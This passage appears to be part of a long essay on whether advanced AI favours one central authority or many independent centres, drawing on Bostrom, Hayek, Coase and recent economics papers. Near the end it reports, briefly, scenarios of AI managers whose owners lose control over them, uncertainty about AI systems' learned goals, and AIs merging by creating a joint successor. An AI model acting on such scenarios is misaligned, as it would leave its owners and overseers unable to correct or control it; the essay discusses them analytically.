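The best-known argument for accepting this danger concerns mass destruction. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far we have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

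The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
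- Motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. If bombs had been easy to make, secrecy would eventually have failed, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. Deterrence would have failed too. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment,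 which is more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people.

To stop them, a state would have to watch everyone closely enough to catch the preparations. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers decide how to respond. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

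Separate states could each run such a system. But if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one state that refused to monitor its people, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would leave every state exposed. This is the argument for an authority above states, in addition to strong policing within them. The case is more direct if the black ball is a weapon that gives a great advantage to whoever strikes first. The danger would then come from governments themselves, and domestic policing would not restrain them.

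Hanson doubts that the world is becoming vulnerable in this way. In a 2018 reply to Bostrom, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He also warned against designing institutions around extreme cases, since other, equally extreme cases might call for less government. His point about data is a fair challenge to anyone who says the trend is already under way, but it has less force against Bostrom, whose black ball could arrive without a prior trend.

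Bostrom argues against waiting for a clear warning because a surveillance system takes years to build and treaties can take decades, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. The Cold War is also discouraging, because both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger and still kept most of their weapons. But preparing early carries risks too. The next government could use a surveillance system kept on standby, and a world government would be, in Bostrom's words, a "single point of failure". He acknowledges that his article does not weigh the catastrophic risks of central power against the others.

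### Would a narrow ban be enough?

Countries can ban a dangerous activity worldwide without creating a world government, as they did when they phased out CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Assadi cites this case alongside the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, with no outside enforcer. Bostrom's proposal is also limited. It calls for institutions that can settle the few disputes in which failure would devastate civilization, but need not make states cooperate on anything else. He also lists modest first steps, such as having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA so that laboratories do not need their own machines.

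The disagreement is about enforcement. The CFC ban never had to overcome a nuclear-armed state that thought its survival was at stake. A body strong enough to do that might also be strong enough to take over taxes, courts and armies. If it could close a laboratory in any country but do nothing else there, the states would remain independent centres on every other subject. But an arrangement in which one superpower could impose its will in an emergency would fail the abolition test, and Bostrom notes that it would work just as well under the hypothesis.

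Several centres of power could share control of a dangerous surveillance system. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance to work only with the permission of several independent parties, and to show each official only the information needed for a legitimate purpose. This would be a polycentric solution to a problem that seemed to require a singleton. It depends on the parties staying independent, and the American party bosses showed how one organisation can control formally separate offices.

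### Races that erode safety

A race to build superintelligence could cause a disaster that none of the competitors wanted. Bostrom describes a leading developer that must either launch its system before it is safe or lose its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere but calculated that it would not. If they had found a 1% chance and needed ten more years to be sure, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

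A singleton would end such a race, but so might a joint project or a binding agreement among the few leading developers and their governments. The race is therefore a much stronger argument for coordination on AI development than for a single authority over everything. It also casts doubt on the breakthrough route, because if cutting corners helps a developer win, the first actor with a decisive lead may have a system that nobody has tested properly, with no second centre of power to correct the mistake.

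### Competition that selects against what people value

Even without a sudden catastrophe, a world could go wrong slowly. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines that people can copy their minds into computers. Some of these uploads save effort by handing more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, first arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. They outcompete those who keep whole minds. Eventually, the economy could be immensely productive but contain nobody who is conscious. In a milder scenario, workers remain conscious, but unending drudgery has replaced play, friendship and art.

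One country could try to prevent this by taxing the outsourcing and subsidising richer lives. But it would then grow more slowly than countries that did not, and would eventually have to drop the policy or become marginal. Selection would operate between countries instead of within them. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control this selection, because a singleton has no competitors.

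He presents these scenarios as possibilities, to undermine confidence that evolution leads somewhere good. The spread of farming is at least one plausible precedent, and as Assadi says, nobody chose it for humanity. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same area of land, so over thousands of years farmers displaced the hunter-gatherers or forced them to take up farming.

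A singleton would have the power to protect what people value but might not use it. Hanson, whose fear is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's, argues in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that competition has kept cultures adaptive, and that strong governments pursuing bad goals could let their societies drift further into dysfunction.

Assadi also disputes that a singleton is the only remedy. Strong coordination among many powers could restrain harmful competition, though Bostrom would count a stable enough alliance as a singleton, so this disagreement is partly about definitions. A strong advantage for defence over attack is a real alternative, because a community that nobody can conquer can survive even if it is less productive than its neighbours. Assadi treats world government, strong coordination and strong defence as three safeguards, and assumes that competition will decide the future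 if all of them fail. Someone who gives each safeguard an even chance of working if the others have failed should then put the probability that competition decides the future at one in eight or more.

Safe borders might not satisfy Bostrom. He would still call it a disaster if communities that value play and friendship survived but held an ever smaller share of the world's wealth, because others would use up resources, mostly in space, that could have supported better lives. People who care mainly about whether such communities can survive and govern themselves have much less reason to accept a singleton to prevent that outcome.

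## Does AI remove the knowledge limits that kept decisions dispersed?

One of the best-known arguments for leaving decisions to many people is that no central authority can know enough to make them well. Advanced AI might change that. The argument began in a dispute about whole economies, but most of the evidence on whether technology weakens it comes from firms.

### Hayek's planner and Simon's limit

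In the 1920s and 1930s, economists debated whether a socialist planning board could run an economy efficiently. Ludwig von Mises thought it could not, because factories and machines would have no real market prices without private ownership. Oskar Lange replied that the board could set prices itself and revise them whenever a shortage or surplus appeared.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that this missed the main difficulty. If the board already knew every relevant fact about resources, techniques and people's wants, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic. But those facts are scattered among millions of people, in incomplete and often contradictory fragments. Many of them concern what Hayek called "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine standing idle or a cargo ship about to leave half empty. A shipper can earn a living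 by filling such ships, using knowledge that will be worthless once they have sailed.

Hayek thought that this kind of knowledge could not reach the board as statistics. Compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences. Some knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot put it into words. He concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

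That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that prices provide this information. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. Either way the price rises, and people who use tin start to economize on it. Most of them never learn why tin became scarce, and they don't need to.

Herbert Simon, who worked on economics and psychology, identified another limit in 1955. Even if all the relevant knowledge reached headquarters, the people there could consider only a small part of it. Some estimates put conscious, deliberate reasoning at as little as 60 bits per second. Organisations therefore divide decisions among departments and layers of managers.

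AI could relax both limits. Hayek's depends on whether knowledge can travel, and Simon's on how much of it the recipient can process.

### A model of headquarters and local managers

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) uses the two limits to model who should own what. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Headquarters owns both cafés under central ownership, and each manager owns one under local ownership. A manager who owns her café is a centre in her own right, while a salaried manager has only the authority that headquarters gives her.

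The parties first agree on who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce something and divide the proceeds according to what each could have produced with and without the others. Because an owner can run her café alone if talks with headquarters fail, she gets a larger share and so has more reason to make the effort.

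Two numbers describe the business:

- λ (lambda) is the coordination gain. It measures how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing.
- α (alpha) is local autonomy. It is the fraction of the value of her extra effort that a manager could get by working alone, compared with working alongside headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

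The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. Three parties can join in six orders. In three of them the manager arrives before headquarters, so she adds only what she can produce alone. In one she is the first to join headquarters, and in two she arrives last and completes the group. What she adds to the complete group doesn't depend on who owns the cafés, so it drops out of the comparison. Let v be the value of her extra effort when she and headquarters work with her café only. The remaining incentives are:

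- under central ownership, λv/6
- under local ownership, v/6 + αv/2

The first is larger when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. Central ownership also gives headquarters at least as much reason to make an effort, so it produces more in total whenever this condition holds. If a manager working alone could get a fifth of the value (α = 0.2), coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable to meet the condition.

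The result reverses if local knowledge cannot be transferred. Headquarters may own the second café's ovens, but it cannot use them without the second manager's knowledge. Owning the second café therefore adds nothing when headquarters works with the first manager alone, and λ drops out of the comparison. Only the owner's fallback remains, so local ownership always produces more, which is Hayek's conclusion expressed in terms of ownership.

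Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI makes much more knowledge transferable. It can read old records, learn expert workers' habits from transcripts of their work, and find patterns no person had noticed. They suggest that Walmart's analysts in Arkansas, working from detailed sales data, may now know more about a shop's surplus stock than the local shopkeeper does. Once knowledge can move to headquarters, central ownership becomes workable, but whether it is better again depends on the condition λ > 1 + 3α. Knowledge can also move outwards. If an independent café can copy what headquarters knows, local ownership may become workable where it was not before.

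### How many units can headquarters handle?

To include Simon's limit, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N local units, of which headquarters can process only K. If the units are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With two units and enough capacity for both, this becomes 1 + 3α again. For a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2, the threshold falls quickly as capacity grows.

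| Units headquarters can process (K) | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 25 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

At a capacity of ten, coordination would have to make effort twelve times as valuable, which few businesses could expect. At a capacity of 100, a gain of just over 20% is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise this capacity because models can read hundreds of pages or more at once, work faster and look up facts in huge databases.

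Part of this steep fall comes from comparing only two extremes, where headquarters owns all 100 cafés or none. If it owns all of them but can process only ten, the model assigns no value to its work with any of the other 90 managers. A real chain could buy ten cafés and leave 90 independent. By the same arithmetic, the threshold for buying those ten would be only about 1.2. It is therefore more natural to expect headquarters to absorb units gradually as its capacity grows than to switch suddenly. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) present it this way in their slides for the paper, with more information moving to the centre as K rises.

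Capacity may also stop growing before it reaches N. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that supervisors will at first oversee more people as AI takes over routine work. That number will level off, however, if each important decision still takes a fixed amount of a supervisor's time. Supervisors' time would then limit K unless headquarters let AI make the important decisions too.

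### What the thresholds leave open

Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If λ is 5 and the threshold is 12, central ownership could still produce more, for instance because effort at headquarters is especially valuable. The fall from 12 to 1.2 therefore greatly increases the number of cases in which central ownership is certain to produce more. It does not show that local ownership was better before AI and is worse now.

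The calculation also keeps α fixed while K rises, although local units will have AI too. Suppose a café owner gets AI tools for accounting, purchasing and marketing, and can now obtain 80% of the value alone instead of 20%. With full capacity at headquarters, the threshold rises from 1.2 to 1.8. Since α cannot exceed 1, the threshold for 100 cafés cannot rise much above 2. If coordination more than doubles the value of effort, good local tools will not preserve local ownership in this model. They might still help in a way the model leaves out, by letting independent cafés coordinate without a common owner, if their AI agents can bargain easily enough.

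Hitzig and Brynjolfsson accept that AI may empower the periphery as much as the centre, but reply that single AI agents have beaten complicated teams of agents in some recent tests. This reply is weak because the tests concern how best to divide a task among programs, while the dispute is about who controls the programs. Even if single agents work best, many owners could each run one, and a large team of agents could belong to a single owner.

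Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several other limits on centralization:

- Signals take time to travel. A trading program or a drone may have milliseconds to react, and a rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth.
- AI trained on past data does better with common situations than with rare ones, where a person on the spot may still have the advantage.
- No contract can cover every contingency, even one between machines, so local agents may need the right to act when something unforeseen happens.
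- Competition law, privacy rules and professional licences can keep decisions apart, and people may simply want a human judge or pilot.

They expect the first two to matter for a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, but say local decisions may be especially useful during a turbulent transition. Better technology does not remove the legal limits, though legislators can, and large firms may lobby them to do so.

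The model also describes efficient ownership, which can differ greatly from who ends up with power. Its parties jointly choose the arrangement that produces the most in total. Outside the model, a firm may centralize because its owners gain even though the total falls, and a government does not need a province's consent to centralize, whereas a chain needs a café owner to agree to sell. The total also excludes any public benefit from having independent centres. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that larger firms could gain political influence through lobbying and control of what people read.

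### Using knowledge and creating it

The economist Daron Acemoglu objected in Project Syndicate in 2023 that Hayek was concerned with how markets create information as people respond to change, as well as how they process existing information. No AI can collect facts that do not exist yet. Acemoglu also pointed out that knowledge does not make a ruler benevolent. Stalin used his knowledge of Ukraine's harvests in the early 1930s to take as much grain as possible while millions starved.

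In the café model, a manager learns her neighbourhood's tastes partly because she will profit from knowing them. If headquarters owns the café and can copy whatever she learns, she has less reason to keep learning. AI might therefore make existing local knowledge easy to collect but reduce how much new knowledge is produced. Headquarters could avoid this if its AI learned directly from customers, or if the gain from coordination gave the manager enough reason to make the effort anyway.

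Simulations have not settled whether AI removes these limits. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), a simulated planner receives a noisy demand signal and a correction from local information. The paper acknowledges that its experiment compares different algorithms for allocating resources but does not yet test them on a common discovery problem. A win for the planner in such a comparison would address the objection from Lange's critics that central planners could not do the necessary calculations, but not Hayek's objection that they could not discover the knowledge dispersed among individuals.

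The economist Carl Benedikt Frey makes a related argument in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025). He argues that central control narrows experimentation, and that coordinated economies are good at refining known technologies but bad at finding new ones. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving processes. Japan then stalled when innovation shifted towards software. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit but fell behind in computing, where Zelenograd, its centrally controlled electronics city, could not match Silicon Valley. In the United States, antitrust action against IBM and AT&T opened markets to newcomers. Frey sees the opposite happening in China, where officials have steered credit and contracts to politically reliable firms and local experimentation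 has declined.

These comparisons are suggestive, but the countries differed in many ways, and Frey chose cases that suit the argument. A central owner with advanced AI could also run far more experiments than Soviet planners could, though a single authority would still choose which ones to try.

Even if Frey is right that centralization slows innovation, this would protect a polycentric order only while centralized powers had rivals who could take advantage of the slowdown. The Soviet Union's weakness in computing mattered because the United States was ahead.

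### Did earlier technology centralize firms?

Easier communication and easier access to information can have opposite effects on who decides. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country could make decisions about war and peace because instructions from home took too long to arrive. Modern communications have reduced ambassadors largely to spokespeople, while computers have allowed nurses to diagnose many complaints that used to require a doctor. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) uses these examples to introduce a theory in which workers handle common problems and pass the exceptions up to a manager. Workers pass up fewer problems when answers become easier to find, and more when the manager becomes easier to ask.

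They tested this on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. The researchers matched the answers to data on each firm's software. They used enterprise resource planning systems, which bring together a firm's data on orders, stocks, machines and staff, as a proxy for easier access to information, and intranets as a proxy for easier communication.

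Managers' autonomy was 0.19 standard deviations higher in firms with the planning systems and 0.19 lower in firms with intranets. These differences are modest, and they might exist because firms that already trusted their plant managers chose different software. To isolate the effect of the technology, Bloom and colleagues used distance from the German town where the leading planning system originated and differences in telephone regulation between countries. The estimated effects were in the same direction, though the researchers admit that these instruments were weaker than they would have liked.

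AI can make information easier both to get and to communicate. An assistant can help a nurse interpret a test on the spot, or it can summarize every nurse's decisions for head office. Whether decisions become more or less centralized will depend on which use firms choose, and the study gives no reason to think that one must always prevail.

Retailers mostly chose central control. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields, an American chain of cookie shops, used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields explained, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked.

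Retail became more concentrated over the same decades. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that firms with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. The four largest retailers' share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Information technology probably contributed, since firms that invest heavily in it tend to grow larger. But private-equity firms were also buying small businesses and combining them, and large chains can get better prices from suppliers even without advanced software. Most of the change came well before modern AI.

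Newer software for sharing tasks within a team had the opposite effect. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, published in 2026, used job advertisements and employees' online profiles to track 3,017 public companies from 2010 to 2019. After adopting the software, companies reduced the share of managers in their workforce by about 3% compared with companies that had not adopted it. Their advertisements for other staff also mentioned skills suited to decentralized work 5–7% more often. Advertisements are only an indirect measure of who makes decisions, however, and a company can usually take back decisions it has left to its teams, as a ministry can with its regional offices.

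### What has AI done inside firms so far?

The most direct evidence on centralization concerns predictive analytics, which uses data to forecast things such as demand or machine failures. Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian studied more than 25,000 American factories and found that those that used it more left fewer decisions to local managers. According to the Kenan Institute's account of the research, the factories also became more efficient. This fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model well, but the association does not prove that the software caused the shift.

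Evidence on generative AI is thinner. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) reports that Google cut its vice-president and manager roles by 10% in a year, and that staff elsewhere were turning to AI for help instead of asking their manager. These cuts don't show whether the managers' authority passed down to staff or up to executives. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) argues that AI can give every worker expert knowledge, but that this flattens a hierarchy only if the firm also lets workers act on it. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) predicts that many firms will not. It proposes, from theory rather than evidence, that as a firm's AI improves and its data accumulates, decisions will move to the firm's core and most jobs will lose autonomy, except those that involve managing the AI.

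People at the top of organizations already use AI more than those below them. Makridis's *The Organizational Transmission of AI* followed more than 30,000 American employees in a Gallup survey. By early 2026, a little over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently, compared with a little over 20% of staff who managed nobody. Local units may get AI too, but so far they seem to be getting it later.

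Large firms also use AI more than small ones. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of the business, based on a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because use was concentrated in large firms. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, found a much steeper gap in 2025. Only 1.3% of the smallest third of firms mentioned AI in their job advertisements, against 49.9% of the largest 1%. The Census figures are the better guide, because Indeed measured size by the number of advertisements, and a firm that posts thousands has many more chances to mention AI.

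An early advantage for large firms could increase concentration, or small firms could catch up as the tools get cheaper. Official adoption figures may understate AI use in small firms, since Bonney and colleagues found that workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not adopted it. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), over 80% of firms reported that AI had affected neither their employment nor their productivity in the previous three years. If that is right, AI can explain little of the rise in concentration so far, and the model's main prediction is still largely untested.

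Headquarters also needs local managers to cooperate while it introduces AI. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain to watch one of several videos. Those who watched one about AI displacing workers became less willing to adopt or promote AI, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The experiment measured intentions, and managers under orders might behave differently. Still, managers who control how AI enters their departments have bargaining power, much as the farmers at the tail of a Nepalese canal did while the dam needed their labour. They could lose that power once the system is running and headquarters no longer needs their help.

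## Does cheaper coordination strengthen one centre or many?

Even if a headquarters knew everything its local units know, it would still have to get them to act on that knowledge. Independent units must instead find one another and strike deals. AI may make both kinds of coordination easier, so it could favour large organisations or agreements among separate ones.

### Where a firm stops growing

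In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) argued that firms exist, even though prices can coordinate production, because using markets has costs. Buyers have to find out prices, negotiate, and make a separate contract for each exchange. An employer avoids much of this with a single contract, under which a worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

Organising work inside a firm has costs too. As a firm takes on more tasks, each extra task tends to be harder to organise, and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment. Coase concluded that a firm tends to grow until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it on the market or leaving it to another firm.

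Suppose a firm spends $50 on searching and negotiating for each task it buys from outside. Organising tasks inside costs $1 for the first, $2 for the second, and so on. The firm keeps 50 tasks inside and buys the rest. AI could change that number in several ways.

| | Cost of buying a task | Cost of organising the nth task inside | Tasks kept inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50 | $1 × n | 50 |
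| Both costs fall by half | $25 | $0.50 × n | 50 |
| Buying falls by 80%, organising by half | $10 | $0.50 × n | 20 |
| Buying falls by half, organising by 80% | $25 | $0.20 × n | 125 |

The boundary of the firm depends on the cost of using the market relative to the cost of organising work internally, so AI could make coordination far cheaper without changing the size of firms. Coase made the same point in a footnote about the telephone, which he said would shrink firms if it reduced the cost of using the market more than the cost of organising.

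Change may be less gradual than in this example. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model in which firms can merge or split. As AI makes it cheaper to keep very different skills in one organisation, and as different markets come to need similar skills, the model's economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones.

### When would a federation merge?

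Coase also concluded that one producer should take over another only if the extra cost of organising the other's work is no greater than the cost of the two trading with each other. Two provinces can use the same test to decide whether to merge.

Suppose A and B are neighbouring states. B spends $100 million a year governing itself, and A would spend $130 million governing B because it knows B less well. The two also spend $40 million a year on negotiations, border checks and disputes with each other. Merging would end that spending and save $10 million a year overall. If AI agents cut the cost of dealing with each other to $10 million, staying separate becomes cheaper by $20 million. But if AI also lets A govern B for $105 million, merging is again cheaper, by $5 million.

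Provinces can make this comparison one service at a time. They might find, much as the American police studies did, that it is better to share a crime laboratory but keep police patrols separate.

The comparison with firms is limited because a province that gives up its courts and police may be unable to reverse the decision, whereas Coase noted that people can always return to the open market if an employer organises them badly. Coase also distinguished firms, which form voluntarily because they are efficient, from economic planning, which governments impose. Like the café model, the figures above leave out forced mergers and any value in self-government.

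### Agents that bargain for separate centres

Much of the cost of using markets is human labour. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. Because an agent doesn't tire, it could start negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental while conducting many other negotiations.

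Agents could also make better matching methods practical. Deferred acceptance, a procedure economists have long known, can match job seekers with employers so that no job seeker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. It requires people to rank all their options, which is unrealistic with thousands of jobs, but an agent could work out a ranking from a description of what someone wants. With similar help, a small city like Lakewood could compare many more suppliers than its staff have time to contact.

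Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, would extend such bargaining to many public disputes. In Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a delivery truck's agent receives a price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and either pays the residents or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach hospital, the other agents drop the price. The agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting a factory's pollution. Automated escrow, which holds money until both sides have done their part, would settle many of these bargains without a lawsuit.

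Krier would keep the state to define basic rights, enforce contracts and forbid actions that no payment could make acceptable, such as releasing a pathogen. His proposal is therefore polycentric within a country but relies on a state in the background, as the field cases did.

### Holdouts and unequal starting positions

One resident could block a deal that everyone else wants by demanding an absurd price. Krier suggests a bargaining club, in which homeowners privately state the least they would accept from a developer and software turns their answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He thinks members would have no reason to exaggerate their minimum, because they would all receive the same price.

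That depends on how the club sets the price. Suppose ten owners would each accept $10,000 and the developer would pay up to $150,000 in total. If every owner receives the highest minimum that anyone states, an owner who falsely claims to need $14,000 raises every payment by $4,000, including their own. The club could instead fix a price in advance and let owners only accept or refuse it. Nobody could then gain by exaggerating, but a badly chosen price would prevent a deal that could have benefited everyone. Krier also proposes taxing people on the values they claim, which would make exaggeration expensive.

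Cheaper negotiation can't fully solve the problem of private information. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary procedure can generally guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of market design, concludes that new technology moves such impossibilities elsewhere rather than removing them. Agents that could prove what terms their owners would really accept might avoid the problem, but few owners would want the other side to know those terms.

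Bargaining also starts from existing rights and wealth. Who has to pay depends on whether residents own the right to clean air or the factory owns the right to pollute. Krier accepts that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply to get cash. He would leave the starting rights to existing law and democratic politics, and offer publicly funded agents or computing credits to people who need them. An agent or credits would give the farmer a better negotiator, but a farmer who needs cash might still accept a low price.

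Better negotiators can also make agreement harder. People have an advantage when the agent bargaining for them is less desperate for a deal than they are. Hadfield and Koh warn that because owners can choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely, they may compete to field the most stubborn agent. Although each choice makes sense for the owner making it, together they could prevent deals that would have benefited both sides.

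### Congestion and whoever runs the platform

When an action takes almost no effort or money, people may do it too much. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job seekers who use AI to send out customised applications. Employers then receive so many that they may find it harder to choose well. Small charges could limit this. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, has introduced a system that lets site owners charge AI agents for access.

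Charges can also move the boundary between centres. Coase observed that a sales tax falls on exchanges between firms but not on the same work inside a firm, so it encourages firms to grow. If a platform charged outside agents but not its own, it would similarly put independent agents at a disadvantage.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A user's own agent can compare several platforms and is more likely to serve the user, but a platform may slow it down or block it. The platform's agent has better access to data and tools, but it may steer users towards what benefits the platform and make it harder for them to leave. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* reports a related finding: "Whoever controls the queue captures the rent." Many cities could bargain freely with one another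 and still depend on one company that decides whose offers come first.

Krier expects competition to protect users, since they can abandon an agent that serves them badly. This seems plausible for agents but less so for the platforms where they interact, because an agent that leaves a platform may lose access to everyone still using it. Separate centres would be safer if their agents could deal with one another across several platforms.

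### Copies that share one aim

Large organisations are unwieldy partly because their members want different things. Employees may shirk, departments may hide bad news, and managers spend time checking on both. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number, so companies stop growing even when a larger one could produce more cheaply. If every worker were an AGI that shared the chief executive's aims, almost all the costs of conflicting aims would disappear. Dai thinks some countries might then put all their productive resources under one AGI and outcompete countries that refused.

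In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines copies of one AI manager replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. The copies would review every product decision, deal with customers and pool what they learned. Patel is 25% sure that automated firms will work roughly like this.

A central authority also needs fewer connections, but cheap communication removes most of this advantage. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count 100 links between a headquarters and 100 units, compared with 9,900 if every unit deals with every other. At $100 a link, the headquarters saves $980,000, but the saving falls to $98 if AI cuts the price to one cent. The headquarters still has more power to enforce agreements, because it can cut a unit off from the whole network, while another unit can withhold only its own business.

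Shared aims don't remove every limit on a firm's size. Coase thought managers of large firms would also misallocate resources by mistake, and loyal copies could make such mistakes as easily as disloyal staff. Hadfield and Koh point out that copies of the same agent may make the same errors at the same time. Automated trading probably worsened the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in market value in 15 minutes. Patel adds that a firm's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses now provide. A firm that absorbed the whole economy would lose much of that test.

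The copies must also share the right aim. Hadfield and Koh emphasise that developers cannot be sure what goals their systems have learned. *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts a related problem in which AI managers would know everything about the firm, while its shareholders would know as little as they do now. The owners could then have very little control over the managers, even if the managers had excellent control over their subordinates.

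Coase thought a firm's organizing costs rise as its activities become more varied or spread out. If he was right, copies of an AI system will help a central authority most with tasks it can repeat in much the same way in many places. Bargaining agents will help separate centres most when contracts are simple and compliance is easy to check. AI could therefore centralize some functions and disperse others within the same industry or country.

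### Promises that rivals can check

Separate centres can use these agreements only if they expect one another to keep them. Firms can go to court, but a government can change the law or ignore the judge. Krier acknowledges that people in power cannot credibly promise not to exploit that power later, because nobody outside can enforce the promise. The economist Daron Acemoglu calls this the political Coase theorem problem. In response, Krier proposes publishing agreements and automating audits to make theft and corruption easier to see. This would help only where voters, courts or rivals could punish the offender.

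AI agents may be able to bind themselves in a way that people can't, by making their actions depend on one another's source code. The prisoner's dilemma is a simple example. Two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point.

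Each player now submits a program that can read the other's. One player's program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If the second player submits the same program, both get 3. Any other program would face defection and earn at most 1, so neither player gains by switching, and no court or shared authority has to enforce the outcome. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this kind of outcome a program equilibrium in 2004.

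Real rivals would have more trouble, because each would need proof that the program it had inspected was the one running and that nobody could replace it afterwards. A government might also hide a second system. Reading the code of a modern AI model reveals little about what it will do, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that researchers only partly understand. Hadfield and Koh mention newer work in which agents act on predictions of one another's behaviour, but a prediction is weaker evidence than a proof.

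Verification may be useful even without automatic enforcement. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could answer sensitive questions under rules agreed in advance and disclose only what is relevant. Rivals could adapt this to arms control by having an AI inspect secret facilities and report only whether they comply. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, and neither would want the other to build it alone. They would also need a response to cheating. The threat of losing a deposit might protect a trade deal, but it is unlikely to deter a state that thinks cheating will give it lasting supremacy.

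### From trading to merging

Dai's 2008 mailing-list post *trade or merge?* compares trading with merging. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because one side knows something the other does not. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but they find it harder to keep managers and staff working towards the owners' goals. Dai suggests that AIs might find merging much more attractive, because two of them could create a third to pursue their goals jointly.

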